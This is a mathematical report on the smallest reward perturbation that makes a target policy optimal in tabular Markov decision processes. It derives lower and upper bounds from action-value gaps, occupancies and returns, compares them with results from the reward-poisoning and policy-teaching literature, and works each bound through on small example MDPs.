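# How large a reward perturbation must be to change an optimal policy in reinforcement learning

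## The question and the choices that make it precise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent looks for the policy, or way of acting, that collects the most reward over time. Changing the rewards can make a quite different policy optimal, though small changes often make no difference. This report examines how much the rewards must change before a chosen policy, or any new policy at all, becomes optimal.

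### Markov decision processes, values and occupancies

The usual model of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, receives the reward R(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. An MDP is tabular when it has finitely many states and actions and R is a table with one independent entry for each state-action pair.

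A policy π is a rule for acting, and a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A policy's return J is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the start. An optimal policy has the highest return, and every finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, tried their method on an MDP small enough to solve by hand, which we call the loop. It has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1, while "move" takes it to the other state and gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Always staying has a return of 10, which is the best possible. Always moving has a return of 0, and is the target policy π† that someone wants to make optimal.

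Returns compare whole policies. To compare single actions one needs action values. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking a in s and following π from then on, and Q* is the same quantity when the later behaviour is optimal. Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. In the loop both states are worth 10, so staying has the value 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and moving has the value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action-value gap, the amount by which one action falls short of another in the same state, is 1. It may look odd that moving has a value of 9 when always moving earns nothing. The 9 belongs to an agent that moves once and then stays for ever, and the 0 to an agent that never stops moving.

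Two further quantities connect gaps with returns. The normalised return ρ = (1 − γ)J puts the return on the scale of a single reward; in the loop it is 1 for always staying and 0 for always moving. The occupancy d(s, a) is the share of discounted time the agent spends taking a in s, where step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ and the weights add up to 1. The normalised return is the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Occupancies depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the rewards, so replacing R with R′ leaves each policy's occupancy unchanged and shifts its normalised return by exactly the sum of d(s, a)δ(s, a), where δ = R′ − R is the perturbation.

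For a deterministic policy one can write d(s) for the share of time in a state, since all of it goes to one action. The difference in normalised return between the optimal policy and the target is an average of action-value gaps, weighted by the time the target spends in each state:

ρ(π*) − ρ(π†) = Σ d†(s) [Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, π†(s))].

In the loop the gap is 1 in both states, so the average is 1 as well.

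### The fork and the rare state

Gaps and returns agree in the loop because the target errs at every step. Two other small problems pull them apart.

The fork contains a single decision. From a start state, the agent goes left or right, and either step gives a reward of 0. The left state then gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the right state gives 0. Each of these states has only one action, which keeps the agent there. With γ = 0.9, the left state is worth 10 on arrival, so going left has an action value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going right has a value of 0. The target policy goes right. Whichever way the agent goes, it spends a tenth of its discounted time in the start state and the rest in the state it reaches.

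Suppose the discount factor γ is 0, so only the first reward counts. The agent starts in a rare state with probability 0.01 and in a common state otherwise. In the rare state, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. The common state has only one action, which gives 0. The target policy takes the worse action in the rare state, so its reward there is 10 lower than the optimal policy's, but its expected return over both starting states is only 0.1 lower.

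| Example | γ | Q*, best action | Q*, target action | Gap | J, optimal policy | J, target | Difference in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rare state | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The rare state has the largest gap, followed by the fork and then the loop. Ranking them by the difference in normalised return reverses this order. The weighted average explains the reversal, because under the target the gap is 1 all the time in the loop, 9 for a tenth of the time in the fork, and 10 for a hundredth of the time in the rare state.

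### Principals, attackers and designers

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied the question from the position of a principal, someone who benefits from an agent's actions but cannot dictate them. Their examples are a teacher who hands out gold stars, parents who allow more television to a child who comes straight home, and a firm that offers discounts. The principal can add rewards to states but may not punish, and has a cap on expected spending. Finding the incentives within that cap that lead to the best policy for the principal is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is much easier when the principal has already chosen a policy. For that case, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) showed in *Policy teaching through reward function learning* that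 a principal who knows the agent's own rewards can find the incentives with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

Ma and colleagues came to the same mathematics from computer security. They studied reward poisoning, in which an attacker changes the rewards in a training set so that a learner that works correctly arrives at the attacker's policy. Better-known attacks target an agent that has already been trained. They falsify what it observes, for instance by altering the pixels of a game screen, but leave its policy unchanged. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) added attacks on the transition probabilities and on agents that are still learning.

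Rewards can also be wrong without an adversary. People find it hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers, so a reward function written by hand almost certainly contains errors, and its designer would like to know whether they are large enough to change the optimal policy. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, list work on misspecified rewards as related to policy teaching. The optimal policy depends on the final reward table, not on why it was changed, so the same calculations apply with or without an adversary. The designer, however, is looking for the largest error that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, rather than the smallest change that achieves an attacker's goal.

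### What counts as success, and as size

An attacker usually wants to force one target policy, while a designer who fears errors is concerned with any departure from the intended policy. Displacing the current optimum never takes a larger change than forcing a particular rival, because forcing the rival also displaces the optimum. In the loop, an agent that moves from A to B and then stays there has abandoned the old policy without adopting the target. Banihashem and colleagues consider a more general problem in which the designer names a set of admissible policies and accepts any of them. A single target is a set with one member, and displacement corresponds to the set of all policies except the current one. They prove that finding even an approximately smallest change is NP-hard in general. Their proof concerns sets defined by listing the permitted actions in each state, so it does not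 show that displacement is computationally hard. Displacement requires only that one rival overtake the current policy.

The answer also depends on the states in which the target policy must be optimal. Ma and colleagues require its action to be the best one in every state, which can be more than an attacker needs. Suppose the left-hand state of the fork offered a choice between two actions. An agent that follows the target goes right and never faces that choice, so the attacker doesn't need to influence it. Banihashem and colleagues therefore require agreement with the target only in states that the target policy reaches, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) fixes the target actions only on a chosen set of states. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that every policy visits every state with positive probability. The fork violates that assumption because no policy reaches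 both of its end states.

The size of a perturbation is a norm of δ, usually one of three. The largest single change, ‖δ‖∞, suits an error bound ("no entry is off by more than 0.1") and is the default in what follows. The sum of absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁, suits someone paying for reward changes from a budget. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of squares, lies between them. One way to make moving optimal in the loop is to swap the two rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. The swap changes four entries by 1 each, so its size is 1 under ‖δ‖∞, 4 under ‖δ‖₁ and 2 under ‖δ‖₂. The norm also affects which change is smallest. Under ‖δ‖∞, an attacker who has altered one entry can alter all the others by as much without increasing the size of the perturbation, whereas under ‖δ‖₁ each further alteration increases it. Ma and colleagues found that attacks computed with ‖δ‖₁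 change only a small part of the data, which could make them easier to carry out and harder to detect. Rakhsha and colleagues note that researchers commonly use the largest change for agents that plan from a given model. They argue for the summed change when an agent learns step by step, since each interference then adds to the attacker's total.

A last choice is what to perturb. So far it has been the reward table, but in Ma and colleagues' setting it is a data set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The learner estimates transition probabilities from the frequencies of next states, estimates R(s, a) as the average recorded reward for that pair, and computes an optimal policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker may change only the rewards, so the estimated transition probabilities stay the same. If a pair occurs n times, the attacker can shift its average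 reward by x by shifting all n rewards by x, or by shifting fewer of them by more. Ma and colleagues prove that shifting all n equally never gives a larger perturbation than shifting them unequally. If a pair has 100 records and each reward shifts by 0.5, the largest change is 0.5, the same as in the table, but the Euclidean size is 5 and the summed size is 50. Results about tables therefore apply unchanged to data sets under ‖·‖∞, but under the other norms they must be adjusted for the number of records.

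### Why the target needs a margin

Suppose that in the rare state an attacker can only raise the reward of the target action. Raising it by 10 produces a tie, and the agent may then take either action. Any larger increase makes the target action strictly better, but there is no smallest number above 10. In general, the attacker needs Q(s, π†(s)) > Q(s, a) for every state s and every rival action a. The rewards that satisfy these conditions form an open set, which does not contain its boundary. The smallest change would have to lie on that boundary, so no minimum exists.

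Ma and colleagues get round this by fixing a margin ε > 0 and requiring

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

in every state s, for every action a other than π†(s). The set now includes its boundary, a smallest change exists, and the target is the only optimal policy. Zhang and Parkes add the same kind of condition to keep the agent from resolving a tie in the wrong direction. A margin is also useful against agents that optimise imperfectly. The agent in Banihashem and colleagues' model may adopt any deterministic policy whose normalised return is less than ε below the best, so the designer has to keep every unwanted policy at least that far down.

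That last margin is in returns and not in action values, and the two are easy to confuse because papers write ε for both. In their extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha and colleagues require ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π. With 20 states and two actions that is more than a million comparisons. They prove that it is enough to check the neighbour policies, those that differ from the target in a single state, and there are only 20 of these. A neighbour that takes a in s has a return that differs from the target's by

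ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = d(s) [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)],

where d(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s, and both action values belong to the target policy under the changed rewards. A margin of ε in normalised return is thus a margin of ε/d(s) in action values.

The return margin and the action-value margin can differ greatly. In the fork, d(s) at the start is 0.1, so a return margin of 0.1 requires an action-value margin of 1. In the rare state, where d(s) is 0.01, it requires an action-value margin of 10, as large as the original gap. In the loop, with A as the starting state, the neighbour that stays in A spends all its time there, so the two margins are equal. The neighbour that moves from A and then stays in B spends 0.9 of its time in B, so the action-value margin in B rises to about 0.11. Anyone who compares perturbation sizes from two papers has to convert their margins first.

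The conversion needs adjusting when the target policy leaves some states unvisited. Any policy that matches the target in every state the target visits has the same return, so no positive return margin can separate the two. Banihashem and colleagues exempt such policies from the margin requirement. They also replace d(s) with the smallest share of time spent in s among all policies that take action a in s and match the target in the other states the target visits. The resulting action-value margin is always large enough, but sometimes larger than necessary.

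### Every deterministic target is within reach

None of this guarantees that a suitable perturbation exists. With a freely changeable reward table one always does, and Ma and colleagues' proof is short. It rests on a one-to-one map between reward tables and Q tables. In one direction, each reward table has exactly one Q table that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. The right-hand side of that equation turns any Q table into a new one, and it brings any two tables closer together by a factor of at least γ, so repeated application converges to the same table from any starting point. In the other direction, rearranging the equation gives

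R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

so any Q table, however arbitrary, is the correct one for some reward table. An attacker can write down the desired action values first and read off the rewards afterwards.

The simplest choice is Q = ε for the target action in each state and Q = 0 for every other action. Every state then has value ε, and the formula gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for any other. These rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same two numbers work in every tabular MDP with that discount factor. In the loop with ε = 1, the reward is 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. Always moving has a return of 0.1 × 10 = 1, while staying once and then always moving has a return of −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the margin is 1, as required.

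Rakhsha and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that maximise average reward per step without discounting, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that a large enough perturbation can make any policy optimal. The target policy must be deterministic to beat every other policy by a margin, because a policy that randomises between two actions can be optimal only when they tie. When the rewards must come from a restricted family, instead of each entry being set separately, some targets can be impossible to make optimal.

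Because the construction discards the original rewards, it shows that a perturbation exists but not that the perturbation is small. In the loop, it lowers the reward for staying by 1.9. Swapping the two rewards achieves the same margin without changing any entry by more than 1. Ma and colleagues' program returned this swap when they minimised the Euclidean norm with ε = 1.

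## The lower bound from action-value gaps

Ma and colleagues put a lower and an upper bound on the smallest change that makes a target policy optimal, using a single number taken from the original Q* table. In each state, subtract the target action's value from the value of its best rival, and add the margin ε. The largest result over all states is

Δ(ε) = max over s of [ max over a ≠ π†(s) of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π†(s)) + ε ],

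with Δ(ε) set to zero if this maximum is negative. It is the largest action-value gap that the attacker has to close, margin included. In the loop, Δ(0) = 1 and Δ(1) = 2. If Δ(ε) = 0, the target already beats its rivals by the margin and the attacker has nothing to do.

When size means the largest single change, the smallest perturbation that makes the target optimal with margin ε satisfies

½(1 − γ)Δ(ε) ≤ min ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ(ε).

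With γ = 0.9 the two multipliers are 0.05 and 0.95, so a successful attack must change the rewards by at least 0.05 times the gap and never needs to change them by more than 0.95 times the gap. As Ma and colleagues point out, the attacker can therefore estimate how large a change is needed before working out the change itself. Q* doesn't depend on the target, so the attacker can compare many targets using one table of Q* values.

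### Proof of the two bounds

The proof rests on a lemma about how far rewards and action values can move apart. Let Q be the optimal action values for the rewards R, and Q′ those for R′. Then

(1 − γ)‖Q′ − Q‖∞ ≤ ‖R′ − R‖∞ ≤ (1 + γ)‖Q′ − Q‖∞.

To prove the left-hand inequality, let x be the largest change in any reward and y the largest change in any action value. By the Bellman optimality equation, an action value is a reward plus γ times the average of the best values in the next states. The reward changes by at most x. The best value in a state changes by at most y, because the maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the number that changes most. So y ≤ x + γy, which rearranges to x ≥ (1 − γ)y. This is the contraction property from the previous section, applied to two reward tables.

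The right-hand inequality follows from solving the Bellman equation for the reward, which gives the action value minus γ times an average of the best next values. The action value changes by at most y and the discounted average by at most γy, so x ≤ (1 + γ)y.

Both inequalities can hold with equality. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every action value by c/(1 − γ), the largest change that a reward change of size c can cause. If instead an action's value falls by y while the best value in its next state rises by y, its reward must fall by (1 + γ)y, with y to lower the action's value and γy to offset the next state's higher discounted value.

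The lower bound on the attack comes from the state and rival action where the gap is largest. Before the change, the rival's value exceeds the target action's by Δ(ε) − ε. After a successful change, the target's value exceeds the rival's by at least ε. The difference between the two values has therefore shifted by at least Δ(ε), so either the target's value has risen by at least Δ(ε)/2 or the rival's has fallen by at least that much. By the lemma, some reward must have changed by at least ½(1 − γ)Δ(ε).

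To establish the upper bound, suppose the attacker adds Δ(ε)/2 to the Q* value of the target action in every state and subtracts Δ(ε)/2 from the value of every other action. The target action's value then exceeds every other action's by at least ε in every state. The attacker can compute the rewards that produce these values. Since no action value has changed by more than Δ(ε)/2, the lemma implies that no reward has changed by more than ½(1 + γ)Δ(ε).

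Ma and colleagues state the theorem for data sets, where the number of records matters too. Suppose that the data set has T records, that the rarest state-action pair has n of them, and that the attacker measures cost with the p-norm (p = 1 for the summed change, p = 2 for the Euclidean norm, p = ∞ for the largest change). The bounds become

½(1 − γ)Δ(ε) n^(1/p) ≤ minimum cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ(ε) T^(1/p).

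The lower bound uses the count of the rarest pair because the lemma guarantees a large change in some pair's average reward without identifying the pair. The upper bound uses all T records because the recipe may alter every record. For p = ∞, both count factors are 1 and the bounds are the same as for a table. For other norms, the counts move the bounds further apart. With 100 records, four of them for the rarest pair, the Euclidean factors are 2 and 10, so at γ = 0.9 the upper bound is 95 times the lower one, compared with 19 times for p = ∞.

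Ma and colleagues' data set for the loop has one record for each of the four state-action pairs. With a margin of 1, the theorem bounds the Euclidean norm of the smallest sufficient reward change between 0.1 and 3.8. The swap has a norm of 2.

### The gap bound in the three examples

The proof also works with ε = 0. The bounds then apply to the smallest reward change that makes the target policy as good as the best policy, and any larger margin requires a larger change. The examples below use ε = 0 and measure a perturbation by its largest single change.

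In the fork the gap is 9, so the lower bound is 0.45, and a change of exactly that size is enough. The attacker subtracts 0.45 from the rewards for going left and for being in the left state, and adds 0.45 to the rewards for going right and for being in the right state. Going left is then worth −0.45 + 9 × 0.55 = 4.5, and going right is worth 0.45 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.5. Changes one-twentieth the size of the gap can close it because they recur at every step, lowering the value of going left by 4.5 in total and raising the value of going right by the same amount.

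The upper bound for the fork is 8.55, and the recipe in the proof produces a change that large. The left state has only one action, so the target policy must take it, and the recipe adds 4.5 to its value. This makes going left more attractive, the opposite of what the attacker wants. To still lower the value of going left from 9 to 4.5, the recipe must cut the reward for going left by 4.5, plus another 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 to cancel the improvement in the left state.

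In the loop, the lower bound is ten times smaller than the change the attacker needs. The gap is 1 and the bound is 0.05, but the attacker needs a change of 0.5. Suppose that moving pays m and staying pays k in both states. Always moving is worth 10m, and staying once and then always moving is worth k + 0.9 × 10m = k + 9m, so moving is at least as good only if m ≥ k. Raising m by 0.1 adds 1 to the value of always moving, but it also adds 0.9 to the value of staying once first, because an agent that stays first collects the same rewards one step later. The gap therefore changes by only 0.1. To close it, the attacker has to remove the difference of 1 between the two rewards by changing each of them by 0.5.

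Changing the rewards differently in A and B doesn't allow a smaller perturbation. The target policy is optimal only if moving is at least as good as staying in both states. Adding these two conditions cancels the future values, so the two rewards for moving must total at least as much as the two rewards for staying. These totals start at 0 and 2, respectively. The four rewards must close this gap of 2, so at least one must change by at least 0.5.

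In the rare state, γ is 0, so 1 − γ and 1 + γ both equal 1 and both bounds are 5. The attacker lowers the reward of 10 to 5 and raises the reward of 0 to 5. The agent starts in this state only once in a hundred times, but that doesn't change the bounds, because Δ is the largest gap in any state, regardless of how often the agent visits it.

### Measuring the gap under the target policy

Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, but after a successful attack the agent follows the target policy. It is therefore natural to measure the gap with the target's own action values instead, written Q† here. Let

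G = max over s and a ≠ π†(s) of [ Q†(s, a) − Q†(s, π†(s)) + ε ],

again set to zero if negative. Here Q† belongs to the original rewards. G is the most that an agent committed to the target could gain from a single deviation, plus the margin. The smallest change then satisfies

½(1 − γ)G ≤ min ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ½G.

A successful change must shift the difference between two of the target's action values by at least G, so one of them must move by at least G/2. A reward change of size x moves the value of a fixed policy by at most x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ). So x must be at least ½(1 − γ)G.

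The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the reward of the target action by G/2 in every state and lowers the reward of every other action by G/2. An agent that follows the target policy then earns an extra G/2 at every step, so the value of every state under that policy rises by the same amount. This increase in future value is the same after every action, so it cancels when actions are compared. The changes in immediate reward therefore raise the target action's value by G relative to every other action, which is enough to give it a lead of ε in every state. A policy is optimal if no single deviation from it increases value, so the attack succeeds. It also meets Ma and colleagues' margin requirement, because the target policy's action values are now the optimal action values.

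This recipe avoids the unnecessarily large reward changes of the earlier one. Ma and colleagues fix all the new Q values and use the rewards those values imply, which in the fork meant a cut of 8.55. The new recipe sets the rewards directly and changes none of them by more than half the gap. In the loop with ε = 1, G is 2, and the recipe adds 1 to the reward for moving and subtracts 1 from the reward for staying, which is the same swap as before.

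Rakhsha and colleagues published a lower bound of this kind in the extended version of their paper, for an attacker who can alter both rewards and transitions. When the transitions are fixed and the margin is zero, the lower bound on the reward perturbation is ½(1 − γ)G. They write the gap in terms of returns, and the identity for neighbour policies in the previous section converts it to a difference between two of the target's action values.

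Rakhsha and colleagues' upper bound is looser when the perturbation is measured by its largest single change. For agents that maximise average reward, they leave the target actions' rewards alone and lower each rival's reward by exactly its own gap plus the converted margin. The largest change is then the whole gap, and dividing the gap between the two actions would halve it. Under the summed norm, however, lowering only the rivals' rewards can give the smaller perturbation. In the fork, lowering only the reward for going left is a total change of 9, while moving all four entries by 4.5 is a total change of 18.

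The target policy's own gap also sets a lower bound for a less direct attack. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can't change the rewards directly but controls a second agent whose actions affect the learner's rewards. They show that the attacker must change the second agent's policy by at least ½(1 − γ) times the gap, divided by the sum of the largest reward and γ times the largest value of a state under the target. The gap here is taken only over states that the target visits whatever the second agent does. The divisor comes from a limit on how far a given change in the second agent's policy can move the learner's action values.

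One example in the paper is a single decision. The second agent plays a or b, and the learner earns 1 for matching it, 0 for not matching, and r for abstaining. By default the second agent always plays a, and the attacker wants the learner to abstain. If r = 0.8, the gap between matching and abstaining is 0.2, and an attacker who could edit rewards would need a change of only 0.1. An attacker who can only control the second agent must make it play b at least a fifth of the time. If r = 0.3, a reward change of 0.35 would be enough, but nothing the second agent does can make the learner abstain, because the learner can always match it at least half the time. The lower bound still holds in this case, but only vacuously.

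### When the two gaps differ

In the fork, the loop and the rare state, Δ and G are equal. Two small alterations to the fork separate them.

Suppose first that going right leads back to the start instead of to a dead end. The agent can go left at the next step, so under optimal play a step to the right only delays the reward. Going left is worth 9 and going right once and then left is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so Δ is 0.9. The target policy goes right every time and never earns anything. A single deviation from it reaches the left state, where the agent earns 1 at every step forever, so G is 9. The smallest successful change is 0.45, as in the original fork. The lower bound from G equals this value, while the one from Δ is only 0.045.

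The next example returns to the original fork but gives the left state a second action, which pays 0 and also keeps the agent there. The target policy takes this action. Under optimal play, going left is still worth 9, and Δ is still 9. An agent following the target policy earns nothing in the left state, so it gains nothing by going there. The most it can gain from a single deviation is 1, by taking the paying action once in the left state, so G is 1. The smallest successful change is 0.5, because the attacker must make the left state's two rewards, 1 and 0, equal. This time Δ gives the better lower bound, 0.45 against 0.05, and G gives the better upper bound, 0.5 against 8.55.

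| Example | Δ | Bounds from Δ | G | Bounds from G | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 9 | 0.45 to 8.55 | 9 | 0.45 to 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Loop | 1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare state | 10 | 5 to 5 | 10 | 5 to 5 | 5 |
| Fork, right leads back to the start | 0.9 | 0.045 to 0.855 | 9 | 0.45 to 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Fork, two actions in the left state | 9 | 0.45 to 8.55 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

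The larger gap gives the better lower bound because both gaps have the same multiplier. G gives the better upper bound unless it exceeds (1 + γ)Δ. This happens when the agent can easily recover from the target's mistake but the target keeps repeating it, as in the fork that leads back to the start. Since all four bounds hold at once, one can compute both gaps and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. The same Q* works for every target, while Q† must be recomputed for each one, but this only requires solving a system of linear equations.

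At zero margin, each gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the other. Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the target. Deviating from the target once can't gain more than switching to the optimal policy, so G ≤ D. The target loses at most Δ per step compared with optimal play, so D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ), and therefore G ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). Similarly, taking the target's action once and then playing optimally loses no more than following the target throughout, so Δ ≤ D. The optimal policy gains at most G per step over the target, so D ≤ G/(1 − γ), and therefore Δ ≤ G/(1 − γ). The fork that leads back to the start reaches the first limit, since G = 9 is ten times Δ = 0.9.

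Suppose an attacker needs the target policy to be optimal only in the states that policy visits. In the second altered fork, this attacker can ignore the choice in the left state, so a change of 0.45 is enough. The lower bounds still hold for this attacker if we take Δ and G over visited states only.

### Discount factors close to 1

The upper bound from G is 1/(1 − γ) times the lower bound, a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. For the bounds from Δ, the factor is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is almost twice as large. If G = 1 and γ = 0.99, we can conclude from G alone only that the smallest reward change that alters the optimal policy is between 0.005 and 0.5.

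Both ends of this range occur, so a better proof can't narrow it without more information about the MDP. The loop has a gap of 1 and needs a change of 0.5 for any discount factor. The change needed in the fork equals the lower bound for any discount factor, and scaling the fork's rewards can give it any gap. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1/99 in the left state gives a gap of 1, and a change of 0.005 closes it. Two problems with the same gap and discount factor can therefore need changes that differ by a factor of 100.

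The upper bound has the opposite problem in the original fork, where the reward is 1. As γ approaches 1, the action-value gap and the upper bound both grow without limit. The gap rises from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 99 at γ = 0.99, while the smallest reward change that alters the optimal policy rises only from 0.45 to 0.495. A large gap at a high discount factor may mean only that a modest difference in reward lasts a long time.

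What separates the fork from the loop is whether the target action and its rival lead to different futures. The attacker benefits from repetition only if a change in reward keeps helping one action without also helping the other. Rakhsha and colleagues capture part of this with a coefficient α. Take two state-action pairs, note for each possible next state the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching it, and add these up. The sum is the overlap between the pairs: 1 if they lead to the next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if they can never lead to the same one. α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs in the MDP. With the transitions fixed and no margin, their lower bound is

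½(1 − γ + γα)G.

The proof tracks the spread z of the changes in the target's action values, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. Closing the gap requires z ≥ G, since one action value has to move by G relative to another. If no reward changes by more than x, the reward changes contribute at most 2x to the spread. The rest comes from differences in future value, which contribute at most γ(1 − α)z because any two actions share at least a fraction α of their next-state probabilities. So z ≤ 2x + γ(1 − α)z, and combining this with z ≥ G and solving for x gives the bound.

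In the MDP used in the experiments, four states form a chain, and an action moves the agent left or right with probability 0.9. Otherwise the next state is drawn at random from all four, so α is 0.1. Including α in the lower bound nearly doubles it at γ = 0.9, from 0.05G to 0.095G, and raises it from 0.005G to 0.0545G at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the bound tends to ½αG, here 0.05G, rather than 0. In this MDP, the upper bound is therefore never more than ten times the lower bound, whatever the value of γ.

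The improvement requires every pair of actions to have some overlap. In an MDP with deterministic transitions, α is 0 if any two actions lead to different states, and the bound is again ½(1 − γ)G. The loop is deterministic, and staying in A and moving from A lead to different states, so α is 0 and the bound remains 0.05, even though the two futures contain almost the same rewards.

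## The lower bound from differences in expected return

For the loop, the gap bound is only 0.05, but the attacker must change the reward by 0.5. Comparing the returns of complete policies gives a bound of 0.5, and the proof is shorter.

### Comparing two policies

Take the target policy π† and a rival π with a higher return. A perturbation δ shifts each policy's normalised return by the sum of its occupancy times δ, so the target catches up only if

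Σ [d†(s, a) − d(s, a)] δ(s, a) ≥ ρ(π) − ρ(π†),

where d† is the target's occupancy and d the rival's. If no reward changes by more than x, the left-hand side is at most x times the sum of the absolute differences |d†(s, a) − d(s, a)|. Therefore

‖δ‖∞ ≥ [ρ(π) − ρ(π†)] / Σ |d†(s, a) − d(s, a)|.

Call the sum in the denominator the occupancy moved. It is small when the two policies spend most of their time on the same actions in the same states. Each occupancy adds up to 1, so the sum can't exceed 2, and it equals 2 when the policies have no state-action pair in common. This gives a simpler bound that needs only the two returns:

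‖δ‖∞ ≥ ½[ρ(π) − ρ(π†)] = ½(1 − γ)[J(π) − J(π†)].

An attacker who wants the target to win by a return margin ε adds ε to the difference in ρ.

If π is the only rival policy, the occupancy bound is exact. The attacker attains it by adding the same amount to the reward of every state-action pair where the target policy has higher occupancy than π, and subtracting that amount wherever π has higher occupancy.

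For the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound with a different denominator, the square root of the sum of squared differences in occupancy. That denominator is at most √2, so ‖δ‖₂ is at least the difference in ρ divided by √2. The smallest change in this norm is proportional to the difference in occupancy. In the fork, it shifts the rewards in the two end states by 0.49 each and the rewards for going left and right by 0.05 each, for a Euclidean norm of 0.70. For the summed change ‖δ‖₁, the denominator is the largest single difference in occupancy. In the fork that is 0.9, so the smallest summed change is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the attacker achieves this by cutting the reward in the left state from 1 to 0.

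### The return bound in the three examples

In the loop, always staying and always moving share no state-action pairs, so their occupancies differ by a total of 2. Their values of ρ differ by 1, so the bound is 0.5, which is exactly the change the attacker needs. The gap bound is lower because it allows for reward changes that keep favouring one action at every later step, and such changes are impossible in the loop.

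The fork's two policies differ in ρ by 0.9 and also have no pair in common. The bound is 0.45, which is again exact.

When the two policies differ only in the rare state, half the difference in ρ is 0.05, but the attacker needs a change of 5. Both policies spend 99% of their time in the common state and act identically there, so changing the reward in that state changes both returns equally. The attacker can change the difference in ρ only through the two rewards in the rare state, and each policy collects one of these with probability 0.01. The policies' occupancies therefore differ by a total of 0.02, and the required change is 0.1/0.02 = 5.

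### How returns and gaps are related

The first section used the fact that the difference in normalised return is an average of action-value gaps. Suppose an agent follows the target for t steps and then acts optimally. If it switches one step later, it takes the target's action at step t instead of the best one, which lowers its return by γᵗ times the expected Q* gap at that step. Repeatedly delaying the switch by one step turns the optimal policy into the target, so these losses add up to J(π*) − J(π†). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, as in the occupancy.

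The argument doesn't require the later behaviour to be optimal. For any two deterministic policies π₁ and π₂,

ρ(π₁) − ρ(π₂) = Σ d₁(s) [Q₂(s, π₁(s)) − Q₂(s, π₂(s))],

where d₁ belongs to the first policy and Q₂ to the second. This is the performance-difference identity. One can therefore compute the target's shortfall, ρ(π*) − ρ(π†), in two ways. One way averages the Q* gaps over the states the target visits, and the other averages the target's own gaps over the states the optimal policy visits.

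The altered fork in which going right leads back to the start shows the difference. The Q* gap there is 0.9, and the target policy goes right at every step, so the average gap is 0.9. The gap in the target's own Q-values is 9, but the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in the start state, so the average is again 0.9.

The Q* version also limits how far the shortfall and the largest gap can differ. The shortfall is an average of the Q* gaps in the states the target visits, so it is at most the largest of those gaps. No Q* gap is negative, so the shortfall is also at least the largest gap times the share of time the target spends in the state where that gap occurs. The largest gap on visited states is therefore at most the shortfall divided by the target's smallest visit frequency. For the rare state, this limit is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which equals the gap. The target's own gaps have no such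 limit, because some can be negative and cancel others in the average.

### Choosing the starting state

Ma and colleagues require the target to be optimal in every state. The return bound then holds for every starting state, whatever state the agent really starts in, and one can use the state that gives the strongest result. Let D be the largest difference in J between the optimal policy and the target over all starting states. Then

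‖δ‖∞ ≥ ½(1 − γ)D.

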